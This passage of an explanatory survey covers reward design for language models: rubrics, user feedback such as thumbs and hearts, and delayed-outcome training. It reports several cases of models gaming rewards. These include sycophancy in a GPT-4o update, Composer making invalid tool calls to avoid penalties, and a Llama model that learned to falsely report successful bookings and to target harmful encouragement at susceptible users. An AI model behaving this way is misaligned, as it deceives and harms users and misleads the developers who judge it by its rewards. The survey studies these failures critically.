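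GPT-5.2 preferred the resulting stories to the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons, and three professional annotators, who judged 500 pairs each, preferred them in 70.5%. The annotators didn't compare the method with a fixed rubric, so their judgments show that the stories improved but not that changing the rubric was the cause. In the automatic results, comparing stories under a fixed rubric had already reached 69.6%, which suggests that changing the rubric contributed little in fiction. It seems to matter more in health, where the gain was 13.4% with changing criteria and ordinary marks, against 8.3% with a fixed rubric.

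The frozen judge may explain why this model could learn from its own verdicts when Cohere's couldn't. But freezing alone isn't enough, since Dash and colleagues also tried a frozen copy of their model as a checklist judge and saw essentially no improvement. Picking the better of two stories may be easier for a small model than checking requirements one by one.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, tighten criteria that the policy always meets and relax those that it never meets even when the rubric is in its prompt. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 61.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 59.4 for the method from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Part of that gain may come from also training the policy to imitate its own behavior when it can see the rubric.

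### Whose judgment a rubric contains

A rubric can make marking more consistent. Gunjal and colleagues gave model judges of several sizes pairs of medical answers, each with one answer approved by practitioners and one deliberately altered. Every judge picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without, and the smallest judges improved most. But consistency only means that judges agree on whether an answer meets the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues' three judges mostly reversed their preference when the rubric was removed, so their earlier agreement largely reflected the rubric writer's idea of quality.

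Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the relevant people have already discussed and settled what the model should refuse and how. They do not study what that policy should be.

Suppose the two lawyers who disagree about the lease each add a criterion to the rubric above: "advises against signing unless the landlord amends the break clause". The cautious lawyer gives it a weight of 3 and the relaxed lawyer −3. Take two answers that meet the first three criteria and make no unsupported claims, one advising the tenant to wait for the amendment and the other to sign now:

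| Advice | Cautious lawyer's rubric | Relaxed lawyer's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the amendment | 13/13 = 1.00 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Sign now | 10/13 = 0.77 | 10/10 = 1.00 |

A judge could apply both rubrics correctly and get opposite rankings of the answers. The rubric's author now makes the subjective decisions, except that the judge still has to interpret words such as "warns".

The lawyers' disagreement is easier to find and settle in the rubrics than in a reward model. In a reward model, it is spread over thousands of votes, and a change of policy may require new labels. In the rubrics, the lawyers disagree only about whether one weight should be positive or negative. The developer can find this before training and settle it by asking how much risk the tenant can bear. Rubrics that a model rewrites during training lose some of that advantage unless someone reads the new criteria.

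## Training on the reactions of real users

Neither lawyer's rubric includes the tenant's opinion, although the tenant is bound by the lease and knows things the lawyers don't, such as how long they plan to stay. A chatbot company can record the reactions of millions of users like the tenant without hiring anyone.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study by researchers at Meta, argues that these reactions are also a better target than the judgments of hired raters, who follow researchers' guidelines that may not reflect ordinary users' priorities. The difference may often be small, though. In the same study, users' hearts generally correlated with the raters' idea of helpfulness. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report from another team at Meta, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that predictions of users' thumbs-up correlated highly with the scores of a reward model trained on hired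 annotators' preferences.

Users can tell whether an answer suits them, but the tenant may not notice that a clear paragraph on the break clause is wrong.

### What users leave behind

| Signal | How often it is available | Main bias | Closeness to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | From a few percent of users | Favours agreeable answers | An opinion, given before the user acts on the answer |
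| Heart or other emoji | On about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages | Favours warmth and farewells | A feeling about the conversation |
| Continuing the chat | After every answer | An unclear answer also leads to another question | Weak, since a longer chat may mean more help or more trouble |
| Complaint or correction | Whenever a user bothers to write one | Covers only mistakes that the user notices | Close for instructions, weak for expert advice |
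| Keeping an edit to code or text | For almost every edit | The user may not have checked it | Fairly close, because the user goes on working with it |
| Returning next week | For every user | Also depends on habit, price and rival products | Closer to lasting satisfaction, but hard to trace to one answer |

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from a small and possibly unrepresentative group of users. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give them. Suppose half of all users like an answer, 5% of those press thumbs-up, and 1% of the others press thumbs-down. Then 83% of the ratings are positive, although only half of the users liked the answer. If people press thumbs-up more readily for a cheerful reply than for a careful one, the ratings can also rank a less-liked answer above a better-liked one.

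Users' ratings may also drift over time, as those of Ziegler and colleagues' labelers did. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average share of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes by the same visitors. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

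People seem to have raised their standard for an acceptable answer without changing which answer they preferred. A thumbs-up also depends on the user's standard. If thumbs ratings drift in the same way, a reward model trained on ratings from March and December will learn that the December answers are worse, even if they are just as good. Keeping one old model in service would give the developer a fixed reference. When Chen and colleagues corrected each model's votes using the changes in votes for other unchanged models, the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

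Some signals of user preference can be collected without asking users to click a rating button. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* recorded mouse movements and gaze in 1,336 question-and-answer exchanges with 59 people. Mouse movements can be recorded for almost anyone using a computer, but they can be hard to interpret, since a user may linger over a paragraph because it is useful or because it makes no sense.

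A follow-up message is more informative. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method then compares the probability of each token in the answer with and without the complaint in view:

$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) \;-\; \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

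Here y_i is the token, y_{<i} the answer before it, x the conversation and o the user's follow-up. If the complaint lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.6 to 0.1, the comma's value is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, and training makes the comma less likely. "YES" would have a value near 0. Like Cursor's hints, this method assigns credit within the answer without a separate reward model, but it works only for mistakes the user notices.

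### Hearts and farewells

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* uses the heart reaction in Meta's AI chatbot as its training signal. The signal had to be common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. Users whose share of messages given hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week. For thumbs-up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down 7% lower. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often. Ten percentage points is about a hundred times the average rate of hearts, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of a few more hearts.

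Users react to one answer at a time, so the usual comparison between two answers to the same prompt isn't available. The researchers instead trained a reward model to predict the probability p that a message would get a heart, using the loss

$$L = -\,s \log p \;-\; (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

where s is 1 if the message got a heart and 0 if it didn't. They used a million messages and included enough hearts to make up 10% of them. A message without a heart counts as a failure here, even if the user liked it and simply moved on. That matters less than one might expect for learning to compare answers. In a test on an ordinary preference dataset, the researchers kept one answer from each pair, labeled it good or bad, and lost only about 3% in accuracy.

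Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. None of those versions had trained to raise that score, however. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7), safety (0.3) and predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

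| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 9.7% is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a Bradley-Terry scale. At a difference of 0.07, raters would prefer the version without hearts about 52% of the time, and at 0.25, about 56%.

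The farewells arose because people often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The reward model correctly learned that farewells predict hearts, but it then scored a farewell highly even when the user had no reason to leave, and training made farewells more common. One high-scoring reply answered a user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you" and wished them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

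The word "bye" can't account for most of the extra hearts. If messages containing it were still twice as likely as usual to get a heart, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. The tone changed more visibly, becoming more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it tended to penalize refusals even when refusing was right. In the lease example, training with it would probably make the answer friendlier without correcting the deposit.

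The researchers suggest counting predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which might allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not at the start. They did not test this. They found that lowering the weight on hearts limited the problem, and at a weight of 0.1 they saw no repeated farewells.

### Fifteen versions of a chat model

Nie and colleagues worked on a model for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was engagement, which they measured as breadth and depth. Breadth was the average share of periods in which a user chatted during a week-long test. Depth was the average amount of use among the people who chatted at least once.

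They built 15 versions, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024. Seven of the eight later versions increased both breadth and depth in live tests. The largest gains, from different versions, were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Not all of the progress came from training, since adding image generation increased breadth by 1.7% in one test.

Depth can rise without anyone chatting more. If one person sends ten messages and another sends two, the average is six, but if the second person stops using the product, the average rises to ten. Breadth would fall in that case, so the two measures are more useful together. Neither measures whether the conversations were good for people.

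The twelfth version failed when real users tried it. Breadth barely changed, at +0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also increased sharply. The team's main reward came from hired annotators, who compared replies for how engaging they were. The team had one reward model for conversations with the public and another for conversations with staff and contractors. The first scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, and the second in only 43.7%.

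Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had over-optimised against the reward model for public conversations. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit and engagement rose again, although one failure is weak evidence for setting the threshold at exactly 65%.

The team also trained models to predict users' own signals, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. It decided not to use these predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, partly because of the failed version and partly because of biases in the data. Users often skipped the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and gave it to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, next to "thank you" and "have a good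 night", which biased the data towards flattery. Users who had enjoyed the earlier messages might also give a thumbs-up to a poor one.

The rate of positive ratings also varied between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A predictor could therefore be fairly accurate by recognizing the type of conversation, without assessing the reply. Such a predictor is of little use in GRPO, because all the replies in a group belong to the same conversation and would get nearly the same score.

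In the end, the team used the predictions for thumbs-up and continuing only as extra scores for choosing among candidate answers, and the model then learned to imitate the chosen ones. Training this way is less likely to exploit the predictor's errors, because every chosen answer is one that an existing model already writes, but it can still happen. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also trained on the best of four candidates, though over about 10,000 steps, and farewells still became more common.

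### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It agreed with or praised users when it should have corrected them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

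Changes that look harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the primary reward gives 0.8 to a careful answer about the lease and 0.5 to one that congratulates the tenant on finding a flat, while an extra reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the extra reward has a weight of 0.25, the careful answer still wins by 0.875 to 0.725. With three such rewards, each with the same scores and weight, the congratulatory answer wins by 1.175 to 1.025. Testing each new reward alone would not reveal the reversal.

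OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment". It wrote that each change "may have" contributed and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so it doesn't establish that the thumbs data alone would have caused the problem.

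Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style than sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific test for. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users than to the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

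The live test was a weak check on training with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI also uses those ratings in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. An answer that wins approval by flattery can score well in both training and testing.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

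### Public votes as a target

Leaderboards based on public votes create similar incentives, even for a company that doesn't use its own customers' reactions. In 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena that the site later described as customized "to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on the site before the Llama 4 release. In their simulation, testing 20 variants and publishing only the best added about 50 points to a score. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them. When the researchers increased the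 share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The site, now called Arena, disputed parts of the study. Its May 2025 policy, published under the name LMArena, restricts the leaderboard to publicly available models but still lets companies test several private variants.

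### A new model every five hours

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on what users do with its work. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated projects, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Their system collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current model, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

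Because of this speed, the model learns mostly from its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's. Nie and colleagues have separate evidence that this matters. Engagement depth was 10.6% higher when they trained on prompts from conversations with their latest model than when they trained on prompts from earlier versions.

In a live test of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code increased by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no sample size or margin of error. The faster replies may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied messages.

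Composer learned two ways to exploit the reward. One involved tool calls, which it has to make in the correct format to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1 and the model succeeds at 30% of such tasks. A valid attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

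In the other exploit, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, so it could avoid losing points for a bad edit by asking a question. The rate of edits fell steeply, which Cursor noticed through its monitoring, and it changed the reward to stabilize the rate.

Meta's data had the opposite bias, because users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. So whether training produces too many questions or too few depends on how the developer scores a turn that gets no reaction. In the lease example, asking how long the tenant means to stay might be the most useful response, but its value appears only in the next answer.

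Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work are less forgiving. Each attempted hack, they write, in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must lead to a better model. That condition is hard to meet, and Cursor's original reward didn't meet it in either case.

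The argument is strongest for programming, where a user may soon discover that the code doesn't work. But even there, Cursor detected the excess of questions by tracking how often Composer edited code, and doesn't mention complaints in its account. Users in Meta's test gave more hearts to the model that said goodbye too often, and the researchers found the problem by reading its replies. The small group of early users liked the GPT-4o update, but wider use exposed the problem within days. Users seem most likely to expose a hack that gets in their way. A hack that pleases them, or that they can't see, may raise the reward without complaints.

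### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested both situations by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The training algorithm made highly rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, without needing two answers to the same prompt.

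In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other settings, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage violence, theft or drug use when the user wanted to hear that. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

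The researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. In conversations that resembled therapy, these users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The others had profiles suggesting independence, and they rated such replies badly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in conversations with them and to respond appropriately to everyone else.

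The average rating would hardly reveal this. Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of harmful encouragement, while everyone else approves only of sound advice. A model that always gives sound advice has an approval rate of 98%. A model that can tell the groups apart and gives each the response it approves of reaches 100%, and a developer who reads a random sample of its conversations will find that nearly all of them are fine.

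Hired raters may be harder to exploit in this way. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. With user feedback, the person who describes the problem also rates the reply, and their description may show what they want to hear.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When the researchers had a trained model write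 out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good.

All the users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward harmful replies. They acknowledge that one of their settings, in which users enjoy a harmful action and then rate the chatbot more highly, is unrealistic. The user profiles also made susceptible users easy to recognize, although the researchers report that the result held when the profiles didn't describe them as gullible. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training. The results show that training can make models more harmful when some users reward harmful replies, but the experiment didn't measure how many real users do so.

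The booking task depends least on unusual users. Anyone might give a good rating to a chatbot that reports a successful booking, because they can't see that the tool call failed. They would discover the failure at the airport, after their rating had been used in training.

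## When the consequences of an answer appear later

Like the traveller with the false booking confirmation, the tenant rates the advice before learning how useful it was. Credit assignment within an answer doesn't help with this delay, because it divides up a score the developer already has.

### What the wait costs

Suppose better advice raises the share of tenants who are content with their lease a year later from 70% to 75%. Most tenants would have been content anyway, and others are unhappy because of a noisy neighbour or a lost job, which advice about the lease could not have prevented. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a developer needs about 1,250 replies for each of the two versions of the model. If 5% of tenants reply, each version has to advise 25,000 tenants. The replies may also be unrepresentative, since a tenant who moved out in a hurry may have stopped using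 the chatbot.

By the time an answer's consequences appear, the developer has probably replaced the model that wrote it. A policy-gradient update can reweight the old answer by how much more or less likely the current model is to write it, but small differences at each token multiply into extreme weights. If the current model gives each of an answer's 800 tokens a probability 1% higher than the old model did, the whole answer is about 2,900 times as likely. Late results are more useful for training a reward model, which can learn from old answers. Longer tasks will make the problem worse, and Cursor already expects feedback to become rarer as its agents take on such tasks.

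### Foresight and hindsight

Delayed consequences can also bias immediate feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that users who rate advice immediately are rating their prediction of how things will go, which the chatbot has just influenced. Training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for raising users' hopes.

They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation:

- Foresight value is the benefit the user can expect, averaged over the situations that the user believes possible after the conversation.
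- Hindsight value is the same benefit, averaged over the situations that a separate model of the world considers possible. That model doesn't see the conversation.

Suppose that after a reassuring answer, the tenant thinks there is a 5% chance of having to leave early, while the world model estimates 30%. Leaving early costs €2,400, so the expected cost is €120 in foresight and €720 in hindsight. More reassurance would lower the first figure but not the second.

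In one method, a simulated user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision, and a world model then shows the consequences. An evaluator compares the chatbot's service with another chatbot's only after this step. The chatbot is then trained on these comparisons with PPO or DPO, as usual.

Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each user could choose one of three options or none, and needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot had every option's price and eight features, but the user had to ask for this information. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the user and also served as the world model. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something without the required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid.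 For example, someone who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

For a 7-billion-parameter chatbot in the shop, the results were:

| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

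In one test, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the product details didn't give a resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model, the cheapest that met the requirement. Training on immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course tasks.

The researchers then recruited 200 people and gave each of them one of two trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. Participants rated the service right after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something learned whether it met their requirement, and then everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

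| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The other three differences are much too large to be due to chance. But the purchases were imaginary, and participants learned the outcome within a five-minute task. The study shows that people judge advice differently once they know how it turned out, but it doesn't show whether they would remember the advice accurately a year later.

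Liang and colleagues also proved that a long enough view of the consequences makes an evaluator's choices approach those of someone who sees everything. They assume that the evaluator chooses as in the Bradley-Terry model and sees N steps of what follows. The error in the difference between two rewards is then at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount on later rewards, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. If each month can be worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, the error can reach 3.1 after 10 months but only 0.05 after 50. The theorem limits the error from stopping too early. It doesn't limit the error from showing the evaluator the wrong future.

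### When a model supplies the future

A simulated future can be wrong. Liang and colleagues reply that the world model isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can't increase its reward by misleading it. That removes the reward for giving users false hope, but training can still exploit the world model's consistent mistakes. Suppose that asking for an amendment costs the tenant €400 on average, through delay and the risk of losing the flat. If the true chance of leaving early is 30%, the amendment saves an expected €720 and is worth asking for. If the world model uses a 10% chance instead, the expected saving is only €240. Simulated tenants who sign at once will then be better off on average, and the chatbot will learn to recommend signing at once.

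The experiments test this weakness only mildly. When the 7-billion-parameter chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, true utility under PPO was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when a larger model did. But an outcome in the shop was whether a product had a certain feature, which is much easier to simulate than a year in a flat. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the simulated user's preference matched the majority every time. Ten matches out of ten would still be plausible if the true rate of agreement were 75%. The check also compared the simulation with people's judgments, not with real consequences.

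Even accurate hindsight can hide an omission. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models had them, one at $770 and one at $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 model. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome gave no reason to complain. Showing evaluators the details of every option would expose the omission. But a real tenant choosing between two flats rarely gets that information, because someone who signs for one doesn't find out what living in the other would have been like.

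### Going back to the user

A developer can avoid simulation by asking real users to rate an answer again later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that requests a rating right after chatbot conversations on certain topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. If the user later opens an email on the same topic that shares enough words with the conversation, the extension shows the old answer and requests a new rating.

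Eight people used it for two weeks. Of their 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 of those 71 conversations, and in 32 of the 40 they fell. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer applied.

The fall in trust had a p-value of 0.045, which is weak evidence given that the researchers tested five qualities. Homework made up 69% of the conversations. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. One participant said that the repeated questions had made them more critical, so asking twice may have lowered some ratings. Although the participants were paid volunteers and the gap between ratings was only about two days, 61% of the conversations had no second rating, and this is the most important limitation for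 training.

### Early measures in place of late ones

Instead of waiting a year for every tenant, the developer could use past cases to learn which early signs predict a good outcome, then reward those signs:

$$\hat r = \mathbb{E}[\text{late outcome} \mid \text{early measures}]$$

Suppose that in past cases, 80% of tenants who asked their landlord for an amendment within a week were content a year later, compared with 60% of those who didn't ask. If answer A leads 50% of its readers to ask and answer B leads 20%, the predicted shares of content tenants are 70% for A and 64% for B. But A may get more people to ask by suggesting an aggressive letter that damages their relationship with the landlord. If only 60% of the tenants who send it are content a year later, the true share for A is 60%, which is lower than B's 64%.

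Early measures reliably predict a later outcome only if the answer affects the outcome entirely through them, and if they relate to the outcome in the same way after training as before. The prediction can also fail if an early measure and the outcome share a cause. For example, organized tenants may be more likely both to ask for lease amendments and to choose good flats.

Operators of recommender systems, which choose what to show next on a website or app, have dealt with this problem for longer. They want users to come back, but can rarely trace a return visit to one recommendation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, a site for finding and saving images, screens early measures that might predict return visits. A measure has to correlate with later visits, be available during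 the session or soon after it, and still predict return visits when the team controls for other signals.

The team studied people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Some actions that seemed to be good signs of this increase became bad signs when the team measured them per image shown and compared them with the user's usual rate. Clicks were one example, probably because they mostly reflected broad but shallow browsing. Saving images and exploring related ones remained good signs. This check would also be useful for chatbots, where *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* found a link between hearts and return visits.

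Pinterest's first attempt at one such reward failed for some users. The ranking system penalized images that people were likely to open for less than a second without doing anything further. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period, engagement and retention fell among users outside the core group. A half-second limit worked better for them. In a month-long test with separate limits for the two groups, sessions with a meaningful action rose by 0.16%, and the number of active users trended upward in both groups.

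Pinterest can measure a change of 0.16% because so many people use the site. A developer of a chatbot for tenants would observe far fewer outcomes, and might never discover that an early measure was misleading for one group.

### Questions that have already resolved

A developer can also train on past events, whose outcomes are already known. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, collected news up to a certain date and generated yes-or-no questions about what would happen next. The policy gave a probability p using only the earlier news, and a separate model with access to later news determined what had happened. The reward was

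$$r = \begin{cases} \log p & \text{if the event happened} \\ \log(1-p) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule rewards honest probabilities. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, compared with −0.76 for a forecast of 90% and −0.69 for 50%.

A 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 5,120 questions, with four forecasts for each, and tested on later ones. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training lowered its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, so the model was barely better than that before training. A model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211 without this training. Calibration also improved, and the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from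 0.22 to 0.10.

Other experiments vary the procedure. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) turns outcomes into preferences, so a forecast of 5% is preferred to one of 10% if the event didn't happen. It also trained a control model on random labels to test whether any improvement came from learning from outcomes or from seeing more information. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real and 90,000 synthetic questions. Its best system, which combined seven runs, had a Brier score of 0.190 and earned $52 on simulated bets, a return of 10%.

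In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the policy also searched the web, with filters that blocked anything published after a question's cutoff date. Training on about 2,100 questions improved calibration by 30–40%, while searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. On 265 test questions, the trained model and Claude Opus 4.5 effectively tied on a version of the Brier score (0.254 and 0.256), but the trained model cost about 5% as much to run.

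Forecasting suits this approach because these forecasts don't affect the events, so one outcome can grade all four forecasts in a group. By contrast, if the policy writes four answers about the lease, the tenant acts on only one, and the result reveals little about the other three. A developer could train a model to forecast how tenancies turn out and use it to judge advice, but that model would have to learn what signing causes, not just what usually happens to people who sign.

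### Citations as a late verdict on research

The value of a research idea may take years to become clear. Two projects use citations from later papers as a measure of that value.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, made 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, and trained models to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper in each pair had more citations. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, although those papers had had little time to collect citations. Training also improved accuracy on pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member, so the model hadn't merely learned to recognize well-known authors.

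A smaller judge, trained the same way, then provided the reward for training another model to propose ideas. Three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's in 81.5% of comparisons. The figure was 73.0% with an untrained judge, so a large part of the improvement didn't depend on citations.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, sorted computer science papers into five classes by citations per year. Their reward model identified the right class 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training. They then used the reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. The share of its ideas that a majority of three model judges rated impactful rose from 30.7% to 51.7%. But the judges disagreed widely. GPT-5.1 rated 19.9% of the trained model's ideas impactful,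 while GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% impactful. One idea, a method for detecting fake faces, included a claim of state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, although nobody had built the method.

Neither team carried out the ideas, so they used the delayed signal to train the reward but not to test them. Citations also depend on fashion, visibility and the size of a field, as Kale and colleagues acknowledge. They go to finished papers, so they reflect both the quality of the idea and how well the researchers carried it out.

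### Should consequences replace raters?

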